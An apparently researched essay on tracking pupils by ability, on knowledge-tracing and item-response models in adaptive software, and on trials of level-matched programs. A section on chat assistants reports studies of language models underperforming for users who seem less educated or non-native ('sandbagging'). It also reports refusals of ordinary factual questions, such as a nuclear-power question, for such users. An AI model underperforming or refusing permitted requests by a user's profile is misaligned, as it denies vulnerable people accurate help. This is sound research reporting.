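The 2026 English study came close to this pattern. Mixed classes moved at about the pace of a bottom set, so setting gave strong pupils faster lessons but left the pace much the same for weak pupils. Research Schools Network's *The setting signal*, a commentary on the study, also notes that teaching in the two kinds of school was often more similar than different. The English study was not designed to test the Kenyan model, and the two countries differ in many other ways. But the model offers a reason why tracking could help weak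 pupils in Kenya and strong pupils in England, since teachers of mixed classes in the two countries were aiming at different pupils.

In many poorer countries, teachers teach far above the level of most of their students. Kaffenberger and Pritchett (2021), in *A structured model of the dynamics of student learning in developing countries*, cite tests from Rajasthan, India, in which eighth graders' mathematics ranged from a second-grade to an eighth-grade level, with fourth grade the most common.

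Kaffenberger and Pritchett built a simulation in which pupils learn only from lessons within reach of their current level, and adjusted it to reproduce results from low- and middle-income countries. In the simulation, slowing the curriculum added the equivalent of 1.6 years of schooling to average learning by grade 10. Keeping every child in school through grade 10, instead of 30% of them, did not raise the share who reached minimum proficiency in mathematics, because those who would have dropped out were already too far behind to follow the lessons.

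The second result relies on the assumption that a pupil who is far enough behind learns nothing. *The quality of school track assignment decisions by teachers* (2023) uses a similar model but replaces the cutoff with a bell curve, so a pupil who is far behind still learns a little. Real pupils who are behind don't always stop learning either. Kaffenberger and Pritchett report that in one long-running survey in Pakistan, the weakest fifth of third graders learned more over the following year than the strongest fifth.

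### Regrouping for part of the day

Schools can match lessons to pupils' levels without tracking them all day. In India, the charity Pratham developed an approach called Teaching at the Right Level, mainly for pupils in grades 3 to 5 who have fallen behind. Instructors give each child a short oral test and group the children by the result. One group might practise recognizing letters while another reads paragraphs. Instructors retest the children often. The groups meet for only part of the day or during short camps.

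*Mainstreaming an Effective Intervention* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2016) reports randomized trials of different versions in four Indian states. The effects in the table are averages over all children in the sample, including those who never attended.

| State | Who taught | Regrouping by level | Language (SD) | Mathematics (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bihar, summer camp | Government teachers, with volunteers | Not recorded | 0.09 | 0.07 |
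| Bihar, school year | Trained government teachers | In 10% of classes or fewer | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Bihar, school year | The same, plus volunteers outside school hours | By the volunteers | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Uttarakhand, school year | Trained government teachers, with or without volunteers in class | In 10% of classes or fewer | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Haryana, school year | Government teachers, in a reserved hour with supervision | In over 90% of schools | 0.15 | Not taught |
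| Uttar Pradesh, camps | Volunteers and Pratham staff | During the camps | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

Training and materials were not enough. In Bihar, two thirds of the teachers in the relevant schools had been trained and more than half were using Pratham's materials, but they rarely regrouped their classes, and scores did not clearly improve. In Uttarakhand, teachers used the volunteers to help with ordinary lessons. Haryana's teachers did regroup pupils, during an hour that the government had reserved for it and its own supervisors monitored.

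The Haryana study also comes closest to isolating the effect of matching. The comparison schools had the same extra hour and used it for ordinary teaching, so the gain of 0.15 SD didn't come from more time in class. The supervision and new materials could still have contributed to it. There was no significant gain in mathematics, which the program did not cover.

In Uttar Pradesh, where the camps produced much larger gains, the share of comparison-school pupils who couldn't recognize letters fell only from 34% to 24% over the study, compared with a fall from 27% to 8% in Haryana. The camps lasted about 50 days, and for many children they probably provided effective teaching where there had been very little. Some of the gain therefore came from the teacher's effort in the Kenyan formula, not from matching. Gains are likely to be much smaller than 0.7 SD in schools that already teach most children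 to read.

All these trials measured basic skills. The main reading test went no higher than a second-grade story, so the trials provide no evidence on whether regrouping helps pupils with more advanced work. Pratham's chief executive co-wrote the report, though she took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

### What low groups tend to get

In Kenya, a random draw decided who taught the bottom class, but schools rarely assign teachers this way. Jeannie Oakes's 1985 book *Keeping Track*, the classic criticism of tracking, argued that pupils in the low tracks of American schools got less demanding content, poorer teaching and lower expectations. If that is right, a low track can harm pupils even when its lessons are at their level.

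There is some evidence of the same problem in England. In *Teacher 'quality' and attainment grouping*, Francis, Hodgen and colleagues (2019) used data on 380 teachers from 126 secondary schools and found that those with strong subject qualifications were less likely to teach low sets. In interviews, pupils aged eleven and twelve described teachers of high sets as more demanding about work and behaviour, and teachers of low sets as too indulgent to be helpful.

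The harm this does to pupils is harder to measure. *Teacher-to-classroom assignment and student achievement* (2020) estimated the effect of moving existing teachers between classes within a school district. The best arrangement produced average scores only 0.04 standard deviations higher than the worst. But this average could hide larger effects on particular groups. If a strong teacher moves from a top set to a bottom set, one class may gain about as much as the other loses.

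One English trial tried to change these habits, partly by asking schools to assign teachers to sets at random. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Setting pupils by attainment unlikely to boost attainment*, most schools did not, and the trial found no evidence of better results in mathematics or English. The trial therefore does not show whether a fairer distribution of teachers would help low sets.

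Labels could do harm even if every set had equally good teachers. In a 1968 experiment, Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, were about to make rapid progress. Those pupils' IQ scores then rose more than their classmates'. *The impact of tracking by attainment on pupil self-confidence over time* (Francis, Craig and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the long dispute that followed. A 2005 review by Jussim and Harber concluded that teachers' expectations do affect pupils, but that the effects are small and tend to fade. The effects were larger for African American pupils and those from poorer families. The review also cited a study that found expectations no more self-fulfilling in tracked classes than in mixed ones.

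Francis and colleagues also surveyed 9,059 English pupils soon after their schools had placed them in sets, and again almost two school years later. The gap in general self-confidence between the top and bottom mathematics sets widened, even after adjusting for earlier attainment. The gap in confidence about mathematics itself did not widen further, and neither did the gap in general self-confidence between the top and bottom English sets. These results only partly support the paper's subtitle, which refers to the "accumulative impact of self-fulfilling prophecy". Teachers may also have used more than test scores to choose sets, such as how keen a pupil seemed, and this keenness could affect later confidence whichever set the pupil was in.

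The finding is compatible with the 2026 English study because the two made different comparisons. The English study found that low attainers were more confident in schools with sets than in schools with mixed classes. The earlier survey covered only pupils in sets and compared the top sets with the bottom sets. A low attainer could be less confident than pupils in the top set but more confident than they would be in a mixed class, where the stronger pupils are in the same room.

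### What carries over to software

A teacher giving one lesson to forty pupils has to choose a single level, which will be far from what some of them need. Adaptive software can choose a level for each pupil without moving anyone to another room. It can therefore match lessons to pupils' levels as tracking does, and more finely, provided that it measures those levels accurately. The benefit should depend on how far the ordinary lesson was from the pupil's level. It could be large for an eighth grader in Rajasthan who calculates at a fourth-grade level, but would be small for a pupil whose teacher already teaches at the right level.

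Adaptive software also needs a rule for how difficult to make its material. In the Kenyan model, teachers pitch their lessons at a high level because their rewards depend on high scores. A developer who optimizes for correct answers has a reason to keep the level low, since students get more of the easier questions right.

The effects tracking has by changing pupils' classmates and teachers mostly don't apply to adaptive programs. A pupil who uses a program in the usual classroom keeps the same classmates and teacher, as does a pupil grouped at a separate table. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Within-class attainment grouping setting and streaming* lists this as an advantage of grouping within a class, because low attainers can't end up with a weaker teacher than everyone else. But neighbours working on different units have less to discuss, and if a teacher leaves the weakest pupils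 to the program while teaching the others, those pupils lose some of the teacher's effort.

The labels that come with tracking may carry over to adaptive programs. If a program reports a child's level to the teacher, that could shape what the teacher expects, even if classmates never see it. Children may also work out the ranking themselves, as those in Kirby's study did, especially if they can see each other's screens.

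## How software estimates a learner's level, and what errors do

Adaptive exercise programs usually calculate a pupil's level from right and wrong answers. Chat assistants often have no record of answers, so they respond to how people write and what they mention about themselves. Both methods produce errors, which harm some learners more than others.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item-response models, which also underlie many standardized tests, place pupils and questions on the same scale. The chance that a pupil answers correctly depends on the distance between the two:

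chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here e is a constant, about 2.72. When ability equals difficulty, the pupil has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if the question is one unit easier and falls to 27% if it is one unit harder. A developer who wants pupils to succeed 75% of the time can solve the formula for the gap between ability and difficulty, then have the program pick questions about 1.1 units below each pupil's estimated ability.

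The program also has to revise its estimate as answers come in. One simple way is the Elo method, which comes from chess ratings:

new ability = old ability + K × (result − predicted chance)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and K sets how much each answer changes the estimate. If K is 0.4 and the predicted chance of a right answer is 0.75, a right answer adds 0.1 to the estimate and a wrong one subtracts 0.3. A pupil who gets three out of four right stays at the same level on average, and one who does better moves up to harder questions.

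Because of these adjustments, nearly all pupils answer about 75% of questions correctly, even those whose levels are years apart. A parent can learn from that figure how well the program has matched the questions to the child, but very little about what the child knows.

An easy target also makes the program slower to detect that it has underrated a pupil. If it starts a pupil two units too low, the pupil gets about 96% of the first questions right, but each right answer raises the estimate by only 0.1, so correcting half of the error takes about 14 questions. If it starts a pupil two units too high, the pupil quickly gets many questions wrong, and the same correction takes about 8. Even 14 questions take much less time than waiting for a school that regroups its pupils once a year.

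### Tracing one skill at a time

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994, follows a single skill, such as adding fractions. It assumes that a pupil either knows the skill or doesn't, and calculates the probability that the pupil knows it. The calculation needs four numbers, which in this example are:

- **Prior (0.4):** the chance that the pupil knew the skill before starting.
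- **Learning (0.1):** the chance that a pupil who doesn't know the skill picks it up from one question.
- **Guess (0.2):** the chance of a right answer without the skill.
- **Slip (0.1):** the chance of a wrong answer despite having it.

Suppose the pupil's first answer is right. The pupil may know the skill and not slip, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Or the pupil may not know it and guess correctly, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The probability that the pupil knows the skill is therefore 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. The pupil may also have learned the skill from the question, which adds a tenth of the remaining 0.25 and brings the figure to about 0.78.

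The same two steps apply to each further answer:

| Right answer | Probability before | After the answer | After allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Second | 0.78 | 0.939 | 0.945 |
| Third | 0.945 | 0.987 | 0.989 |

Programs typically end practice when the probability reaches a mastery threshold of 0.95. Two right answers fall just short, so this pupil needs three in a row. A mistake on the third question would lower the probability to 0.72, and the pupil would then need two more right answers.

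Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) explain in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* that a threshold of 0.95 lets about 5% of pupils move on without the skill. Raising it would reduce that share, but would give everyone else more practice that they don't need.

### One set of numbers for every pupil

Developers often fit the four numbers to the pooled answers of many pupils, which causes errors if those pupils learn at different speeds. Doroudi and Brunskill tested this with simulated pupils, so they knew who had learned the skill. Slow learners had a 5% chance of learning the skill from each question, and fast learners had a 30% chance. A single model fitted to an equal mix of the two estimated the chance at 9.6%.

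Doroudi and Brunskill then compared several rules for ending practice, using 5,000 simulated pupils of each kind. Extra questions are those a pupil answered after learning the skill.

| Rule for ending practice | Slow learners moved on without the skill | Fast learners moved on without the skill | Extra questions, slow | Extra questions, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
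| A separate model for each kind | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

The shared model moved some slow learners on too early because it estimated that they learned almost twice as fast as they did. It also underestimated how quickly fast learners learned, so it held them back with about two more unnecessary questions than a model of their own would have given them.

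The three-in-a-row rule, which the homework platform ASSISTments has used, doesn't depend on a learning rate that could be wrong, yet it was still worse for slow learners. A pupil who guesses correctly a fifth of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting any particular three questions right, but about an 11% chance of getting three in a row right at some point over 20 questions. Slow learners spend longer without the skill, so they have more opportunities for a lucky run.

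In a course of 40 such skills, the shared model would move a slow learner past about two unlearned skills, and a fast learner past almost none. The difference could grow if later skills build on earlier ones.

Adaptive practice was still much fairer than giving everyone the same number of questions. A fixed amount of practice would have to include about 46 unnecessary questions per pupil to make the gap between slow and fast learners as small as the shared model did.

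Corbett and Anderson had noticed the problem with real students in 1994. Weaker students got more practice than stronger ones but still less than they needed, while stronger students got more than they needed. Adjusting the model's parameters for each student improved its predictions of test scores. In later experiments, weaker students still tended to score lower, even though the model rated nearly all students as having mastered the material.

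A second simulation by Doroudi and Brunskill suggests a reason. This time, each pupil's chance of a right answer rose a little with each question. Bayesian knowledge tracing has no category for a pupil who half knows a skill. The model that fit the data had a slip rate of 41%, meaning that it expected pupils who knew the skill to get 41% of questions wrong. It could therefore classify a pupil who got about half of the questions wrong as knowing the skill. When the model classified the skill as mastered, slow learners had a 49% chance of getting the next question right and fast learners had a 60% chance. Fitting a separate model to each kind of learner left the 11-point gap in place.

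A model that assumed gradual learning and re-estimated each pupil's ability and speed after every answer brought both groups to about 96%. But when that assumption was wrong, as with the all-or-nothing learners from the first simulation, it gave slow learners an average of 19 unnecessary questions and fast learners 10. In *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022) proposed another model that adjusts to individuals as they use it, and found it more effective and more equitable than the standard version.

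Simulations like these show that a shared model can serve slow learners poorly, but not how often this happens in classrooms, where pupils differ in more than speed.

### Newer tests on recorded answers

Researchers have since checked whether the models predict some groups of real pupils less accurately than others. The results for Bayesian knowledge tracing are mostly reassuring. In 2024 Zambrano and co-authors found nearly equal accuracy across demographic groups. In 2025 Stinar and co-authors studied a commercial tutoring program and found small overall differences in accuracy between pupils of different reading ability, but much larger ones on particular skills.

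*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes those two results and reports tests of four neural networks that predict a pupil's next answer from all their earlier answers. The tests used 15.9 million answers from Eedi, an online mathematics platform. Accuracy was measured as the chance that a model rates a randomly picked right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly picked wrong one. For all four networks, this figure was 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points lower for pupils who qualified for free school meals or related funding.

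The most accurate network was about four points more accurate overall than the others, and its gap was only half a point wider. It therefore almost certainly predicted poorer pupils' answers better than the other networks did. Dang and colleagues describe it as the most biased, but a school that rejected it for that reason would probably get worse estimates for poorer pupils.

Two standard methods of reducing bias during training barely changed the gap. Dang and colleagues do not say whether the gap harms pupils. Less accurate predictions for poorer pupils could mean that a model underrates them, overrates them, or does some of each. The results also depended on the minimum score counted as correct. In data from the Open University, a British distance-learning university, a gender gap appeared when that minimum was 40 or 70, but not when it was 60.

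Even a good estimate can lead to a bad decision if the threshold is wrong for the model. In the worked example above, a pupil with a 0.95 probability of knowing the skill has a 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865 chance of getting the next question right. Because of slips, even a pupil who certainly knew the skill would have only a 0.90 chance. Neural networks usually predict the chance that the next answer is right, so a developer who switched to one and kept the old threshold of 0.95 might let almost nobody advance.

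*One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) compares models on recorded answers from ASSISTments, counting each pupil's practice on each skill as one case. At a mastery threshold of 0.80, Bayesian knowledge tracing would have let pupils advance in 89% of cases, and a neural network in only 11%.

Stricter thresholds restricted access without reliably narrowing the gap between weaker and stronger pupils' later answers. In the most extreme setting, the strongest quarter of pupils advanced 3.26 times as often as the weakest quarter. The difference would probably be smaller in a live program, where pupils who hadn't reached the threshold could keep practising. Meng and colleagues replayed old records and counted pupils as not advancing if they hadn't reached the threshold by their last recorded answer.

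Stricter thresholds may also have benefits that a replay can't detect. Meng and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Matayoshi and co-authors that randomly assigned mastery rules in ALEKS, a commercial learning program. The stricter rule modestly improved students' retention, though the effect varied between students and subjects. Developers setting the threshold therefore choose between better retention and earlier access to the next unit, and their choice affects slower learners most.

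Software can also act only on estimates with fairly high confidence. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that withhold about a fifth of their predictions. The models withheld predictions at similar rates for boys and girls and for pupils of different ability, but more often for older pupils, probably because older pupils get harder questions. When a model withholds a prediction, the program could ask another question or alert the teacher.

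### What a chat assistant has to go on

A chat assistant may have to estimate a learner's level without graded answers, using the wording of the question and whatever the person has said about their age, schooling or background. Products with memory can carry these details into later conversations.

Adjusting to such cues can help. A ten-year-old who asks why the sky is blue doesn't need an equation. "Air scatters blue light more than red light" is simple and true, while "The sky reflects the sea" is just as simple but false. Whether a simple explanation suits learners or holds them back depends on their level, but a false one misleads everyone who believes it. Most studies of chat assistants measure either the simplicity or the accuracy of answers, and we can infer little about one from a finding about the other.

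### Less accurate answers

Perez and co-authors reported in 2022 that language models could give less accurate answers to people who seemed uneducated, a behaviour they called "sandbagging". They put a short biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. One suggested cause is that developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters who don't know a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe.

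*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (2024) describes a similar test, with other models and reasoning questions, that did not replicate the finding. Accuracy fell by about 1% with either kind of biography, and neither drop was statistically significant.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, ran a larger test on three models of the time. They asked 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 multiple-choice science questions, each with and without a biography before it. Some of the biographies were pairs that differed only in education. The table shows the percentage of science questions that each model answered correctly.

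| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

The three models behaved quite differently. GPT-4 showed no significant effect here, but it lost two or three points with some less educated users in another part of the study. Llama, by far the smallest, did worse with every biography than without one, and worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one. The presence of any biography seems to have lowered its accuracy, so its results are weak evidence of bias against less educated people. Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian, but by less than one point for the more educated one.

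On TruthfulQA, all three models were also significantly less accurate for users whose biographies were written in non-native English than when the models got no biography. The drop was largest for those who had little schooling as well.

Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals, which counted as failures to answer correctly. Claude declined 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a user biography. It refused to tell one such user which radioactive process nuclear power plants use, but told other users.

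Some published replies suggest that part of the effect may also come from the model imitating the user. The biographies were in the first person, and Claude sometimes answered as if it were the person described. Asked about beating inflation, it wrote in broken English that people in "my village" don't worry about such things. This imitation might happen less often in a tutoring product that gives the model a clear role. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures. One less educated user was a Russian villager named Alexei who loved fishing and old cars.

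MIT News' *Study*, a 2026 article about this research, describes the three as leading AI models, but all date from 2024 or earlier. It is unclear whether today's assistants still give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated, because the closest newer tests measured other things.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 openly available models on writing tasks. One model translated each of a set of real Chinese requests into English at several levels of fluency, and another rated the responses on a five-point scale. The tested models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but poorly organized requests with a limited vocabulary tended to get responses with the same weaknesses.

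Each one-point improvement in one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised response quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points, while making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21. One aspect was how fully the request developed its ideas, and a human helper would also respond less well to a vague request. The ratings agreed only moderately with human judgements. The study is good evidence that less fluent users get less useful help with writing, but it doesn't show that they get more false answers.

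Personalization based on other user details has had mixed effects on accuracy. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that, in eight of nine models, personalization made no significant difference to how often the model agreed with a user's mistaken belief on factual questions. But *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that simulated users learned facts less well from a model when it was personalized.

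### Simpler explanations

Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, studied difficulty instead of accuracy. They told nine models that the student was, for example, "low-income" or "female". In one task, the model chose among ready-made explanations of the same subject at up to five levels of difficulty. In the other, it wrote its own explanation, and the researchers calculated its reading grade level.

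The models treated students differently by income, disability, sex, race, religion and national origin, with some of the largest differences for income and disability. The differences didn't always follow stereotypes. When choosing among news articles, GPT-4o gave easier ones to female students than to male students, but harder ones to disabled students than to others. When it wrote its own explanations, it gave disabled students simpler text. Its explanation of exchange rates for a low-income student described swapping apples for oranges, while the one for a high-income student mentioned international business.

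Weissburg and colleagues divided each difference by the spread of scores within its group. Their bias scores therefore show which students got easier material, but not whether it was slightly easier or several school grades easier.

*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested how four models, including GPT-4o, explained mathematics and science problems to fictional Indian and American students. The explanations for the most privileged profiles were up to 2.55 school grades harder to read than those for the most marginalized. Reading-level formulas mostly measure word and sentence length, so the simpler explanations might have been equally correct and perhaps clearer.

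In one comparison, students from poor families or oppressed castes at India's most selective engineering institutes got text about 0.9 grades simpler than their more privileged classmates did. The simpler text is harder to defend as helpful adjustment here, because all of these students had won places at the same institutes, so income and caste were poor reasons to expect them to need easier explanations.

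The newest of these tests, *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), measures how models teach over a whole conversation. It paired five AI tutors with a simulated student that followed the same instructions every time. Only the description of the student given to the tutor changed, for instance from a native English speaker to a non-native one. Another model then judged whether the tutor spotted mistakes, withheld the answer, broke the problem into steps, suggested a next step and corrected errors in a suitable tone.

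Zhao and colleagues measured differences on a scale where 0 means neither description got consistently better scores and 1 means the same one always did. They treated 0.10 as large enough to matter. In physics, the average first-language difference was 0.28 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.21 for GPT-5-mini, the most recent model they tested. Special training in tutoring roughly doubled the first-language difference in mathematics for one small model, from 0.07 to 0.14.

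These averages don't include the direction of the differences, so we can't tell from them whether non-native speakers got better or worse teaching. But the student was the same, so the tutors were responding to a label that carried no information about the student's ability.

Language models seem to show less bias when they have better information about the student. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) analysed 243,000 responses from six models and found that the size of the bias depended heavily on how much information the model had about the student. It recommends that educational systems collect detailed, objective information instead of relying on brief demographic descriptions. A chat tutor could collect it by setting a few questions before explaining anything, then adjust to the answers as exercise programs do.

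## Trials of software that adapts to level

An accurate estimate of a pupil's level is useful only if matching material to it helps the pupil learn. Most trials of adaptive software can't show whether it does, because they compare pupils who got a program with pupils who got none. Those with the program also got new exercises, instant feedback and often more time on the subject. Two experiments avoided this problem by giving every pupil practice software and varying only whether it adapted to them.

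### Changing only the level of the exercises

De Barros and Ganimian, in *Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction?*, gave a mathematics program called Mindspark to 1,528 pupils in grades 6 to 8 in Rajasthan, India. Mindspark starts with a short test that places each pupil at a grade level. A random half of the pupils in each class then got exercises at their measured level, while the other half got only exercises for the grade they were enrolled in. Neither the pupils nor their teachers knew who had which version.

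The grade-level version still adapted a little. A sixth grader who struggled with fractions could slow down and review other sixth-grade material, but could not go back to the basic number sense that fractions depend on. The experiment therefore tested whether it helps to give pupils material from other grades, which most of them needed. The average sixth grader was working at a fourth-grade level, and some were at a second-grade level.

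After nine months, pupils with level-matched exercises scored 0.05 SD higher than the others on a mathematics test that the researchers had designed, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% CI −0.02 to 0.13). Among the quarter of pupils with the lowest starting scores, the difference was 0.22 SD, which implies an average difference of roughly zero for the other three quarters combined.

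The program moved weak pupils on to harder work. Seventh graders using the level-matched version started, on average, on fourth-grade exercises and reached fifth- or sixth-grade ones by the end. The weakest quarter of pupils also improved more on questions new to the final test than on those repeated from the first test, so they had not simply memorized answers.

The figure of 0.22 SD is less certain because about 29% of the pupils missed the final test. The share was similar in both groups (31% with level-matched exercises and 28% without), and reweighting the remaining pupils to resemble the original sample barely changed the average effect. A stricter check, which put bounds on how far dropout could have distorted the average effect, gave a lower bound that was positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither check covered the effect on the weakest quarter.

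The researchers also looked for differences by sex and grade as well as by starting score. At the usual threshold, each test has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm, so three independent tests have about a 14% chance of producing at least one. After correcting for multiple tests, the gain for the weakest quarter was significant only at the looser 10% level. When de Barros and Ganimian ranked pupils by Mindspark's own placement test instead, weak pupils again seemed to benefit more, but the result was not significant after the correction. They had registered these comparisons in advance, which at least rules out a search through dozens of subgroups for one that worked.

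The typical pupil used the software for only 329 minutes in nine months, or about five and a half hours. A gain of 0.22 SD from so little practice would be remarkable, and the true effect on weak pupils is probably smaller. On the other hand, the schools selected pupils by an entrance exam and taught in English. Their pupils probably varied less in level than those in ordinary government schools, so matching the software to each pupil's level could help less.

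*The effect of adaptive versus static practicing on student learning* (Van Klaveren et al., 2017) describes the other experiment, in which Dutch secondary school pupils used either an adaptive practice program or a static one, whose exercises did not adjust to the pupil. Pupils with the adaptive version got harder exercises, practised for longer and answered fewer questions correctly. Despite the extra practice, their test scores were no better on average, and higher-ability pupils scored 0.08 SD higher with the static version.

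The Dutch and Indian results are compatible, because the software adapted in different directions. In Rajasthan it mostly sent pupils back to material from earlier grades, while in the Netherlands it made the work harder overall. Van Klaveren and colleagues describe the static version as test preparation, so its exercises may also have been closer to the final test. Dutch schools also sort pupils into different types of secondary education at about age twelve, so their classes contain a narrower range of levels.

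Researchers in Andhra Pradesh, a state in southeastern India, tested how far back a mathematics program should go when a pupil can't solve a problem. They gave pupils in the same schools one of two versions. One returned to material from up to three or four grades earlier, and the other went back one grade at most. Neither pupils nor teachers knew who had which version. In preliminary results posted on the American Economic Association's trial registry (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), pupils with the deeper review scored about one percentage point (0.2 standard deviations) higher.

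One point equals 0.2 SD only if the SD is about five points, which means most scores lie close together. The scores also came from the software's own tests, while de Barros and Ganimian used a separate test. So the result is modest evidence that going further back did no harm over the period studied, and may have helped.

### What comes with the software

The best-known trial of Mindspark tested a much larger package. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian recruited 619 pupils from government secondary schools in Delhi and allocated vouchers for after-school centres by lottery. They report in *Disrupting Education* (2016) that after four and a half months, lottery winners scored 0.36 SD higher than losers in mathematics and 0.22 SD higher in Hindi. These figures include all winners, however often they attended. The researchers estimated that attending for 90 days would raise scores by 0.59 SD in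 mathematics and 0.36 SD in Hindi.

The centres offered 90 minutes of instruction a day, six days a week, so a lottery winner could get nine extra hours a week. Pupils spent half of that time on the software and the other half with a teaching assistant, in groups of 12 to 15. Besides matching pupils' levels, the software gave feedback on wrong answers, drew on exercises that specialists had checked, and included games and leaderboards. Some of these features could help and others could do harm, such as leaderboards that make pupils anxious, but the lottery measured only their combined effect.

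Practice time can raise scores even when everyone has access to the same program. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) found that supervised practice on Khan Academy in India raised scores by almost half a standard deviation.

De Barros and Ganimian argue that if matching had driven the gains in Delhi, their own experiment should have found an average effect well above 0.13 SD, even allowing for lighter use. But ninety days at the Delhi centres included about 67 hours on the software, about twelve times as much as the typical pupil got in their experiment. If gains are proportional to time, five and a half hours of the *whole* Delhi program would have produced only about 0.05 SD, the same as the average effect they found for matching alone. Their experiment is good evidence that a few hours of matched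 exercises do little for most pupils, but it can't show what 67 hours would do.

### Mindspark in ordinary school hours

Few governments could afford to open after-school centres for every child. Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, tested a version that government schools in Rajasthan could fit into the school day. They paired 80 schools by size and randomly picked one from each pair. The chosen schools got a computer lab and an assistant to look after the machines, and about 6,500 pupils in grades 1 to 8 used Mindspark there. Where there weren't enough computers, pupils shared them in pairs.

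Lab periods took up the equivalent of a quarter of the usual mathematics and Hindi lessons in grades 1 to 5, and 40% to 50% in grades 6 to 8. After 18 months, pupils in these schools were ahead of those in comparison schools by 0.22 SD in mathematics and 0.20 SD in Hindi. The comparison pupils had gained 0.47 SD and 0.31 SD over the same period, so the program increased gains by about half in mathematics and two thirds in Hindi. The effects are smaller than in Delhi, but they were measured across whole schools instead of among children who had volunteered for extra lessons.

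Schools made room for some of the lab periods by cutting other subjects, so pupils in grades 6 to 8 had about 25% more time for mathematics and Hindi than those in the comparison schools. The extra time doesn't seem to explain the gains, because the effects were nearly the same when Muralidharan and Singh kept only the classes with the same total time as their paired school. An hour on Mindspark apparently taught pupils more than an hour of ordinary teaching, though the trial does not show how much of the difference came from matching the work to each pupil's level and how much from feedback, better exercises or having to answer questions constantly.

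Strong and weak pupils gained similar amounts, measured in standard deviations. There was some sign that weaker pupils gained more in Hindi, but no sign of a difference in mathematics. But weak pupils gained more relative to what they would otherwise have learned, because ordinary lessons taught them so little. In the comparison schools, pupils with lower starting scores learned less over the following months.

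Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak pupil would normally gain 0.2 SD and a strong one 0.6 SD. If the program adds 0.2 SD to each, the weak pupil gains 100% more than normal and the strong pupil a third more, but the gap between them grows by 0.4 SD with or without the program. Mindspark likewise raised the attainment of weak pupils, but they still fell further behind their classmates.

The pattern of correct answers suggests that the matching worked as intended. The weakest third of pupils gained more than the strongest third on easy questions, and in mathematics the strongest third gained more on hard ones. As in the Kenyan trial, though, any effective program might produce some of this pattern.

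The effect barely grew after the second year. Pupils were 0.22 SD ahead in mathematics at the end of that year and 0.24 SD ahead a year later, although Muralidharan and Singh estimate that the third year added 0.10 SD of new learning. They also estimate that only 60% to 70% of an advantage in test scores lasts from one year to the next, so doubling the length of such a program wouldn't double its effect. At 65%, a lead of 0.22 SD shrinks to about 0.14 SD within a year, and the 0.10 SD of new learning raises it to 0.24 SD.

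In the third year, the program also ran in a cheaper form, with one lab assistant for every three or four schools. Pupils used the software about 15% less, and the estimated yearly gain in mathematics fell from 0.14 SD to 0.10 SD, though the drop could be due to chance. The researchers had planned to follow the pupils for longer, but the pandemic closed schools for about 18 months soon after the third year ended. Nobody knows whether the gains affected how long these pupils stayed in school or what they studied.

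### The missing gain on school exams

Mindspark did not raise scores on the standardized school exams that pupils in Rajasthan take in grades 5 and 8. Muralidharan and Singh found slightly negative effects in mathematics and Hindi, neither of them significant, and no clear difference in effect between strong and weak pupils.

The most likely reason is that these exams test grade-level material, while most pupils were practising easier material. Over 97% of the roughly 3.7 million mathematics items that Mindspark gave to eighth graders in the second year came from earlier grades, as did over 80% of the items for fifth graders. A thirteen-year-old who has learned long division may do much better on the researchers' test, which covered a wide range of levels, but no better on an exam about linear equations.

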